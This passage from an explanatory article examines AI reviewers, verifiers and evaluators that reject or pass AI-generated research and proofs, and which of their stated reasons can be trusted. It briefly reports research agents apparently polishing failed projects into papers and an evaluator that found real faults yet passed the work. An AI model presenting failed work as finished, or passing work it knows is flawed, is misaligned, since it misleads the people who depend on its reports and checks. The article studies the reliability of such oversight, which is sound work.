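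Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the AI reviewer's record does not show that it could recognise good research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right every time. To measure its false rejections, the researchers would have to give it good papers too. The agents had no option to finish without a paper, which may have encouraged them to polish a failed project. But they had time to start again, and each left more than half of its budget for model use unspent.

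A second run of the changed-data project, using GPT-5.6 Sol with different software, ended much the same way. The project still had only two research questions, and the human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The researchers released the reviews and much of the agents' work so that others can judge the results.

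### What did the rejecting

These systems used five kinds of check, often in combination.

| What rejected the work | Example | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A model's judgement | Aletheia's verifier reads a proof | Invalid steps that seem convincing, and misread questions |
| Written criteria, applied by a model | Anthropic's evaluator scores a web page | Qualities that the criteria leave out |
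| A running program | Anthropic's evaluator tries the record button | Faults in features that it doesn't try |
| A proof checker | Lean checks a formal proof | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| A person | The original authors review an agent's paper | Errors that take longer to find than the reviewer has |

The table helps explain when a stated reason can be trusted, but it doesn't rank the checks, because they faced different tasks. If Lean rejects a formal proof and reports that a step doesn't follow, that step caused the rejection. If an evaluator reports that a record button doesn't record, a developer can press the button to confirm that this is true, but the evaluator might still have failed the application for another reason. In Anthropic's early runs, the evaluator found real faults and passed the work anyway.

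Anthropic's fixed thresholds removed some of the evaluator's discretion. A failing score on any one criterion failed the whole stage, so we know how the score affected the decision. We still don't know whether the fault described in the critique led the evaluator to give that score. When Aletheia's verifier or the research agents' reviewer rejects a draft, it is uncertain even whether a particular criticism affected the verdict.

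The order of the checks matters too. Feng and colleagues used Aletheia's verifier first because they had too few experts to read answers to all 700 problems. The experts then caught 137 flawed answers that the verifier had passed. But they could not have found any correct proofs that it had rejected, because they saw only the answers it passed.
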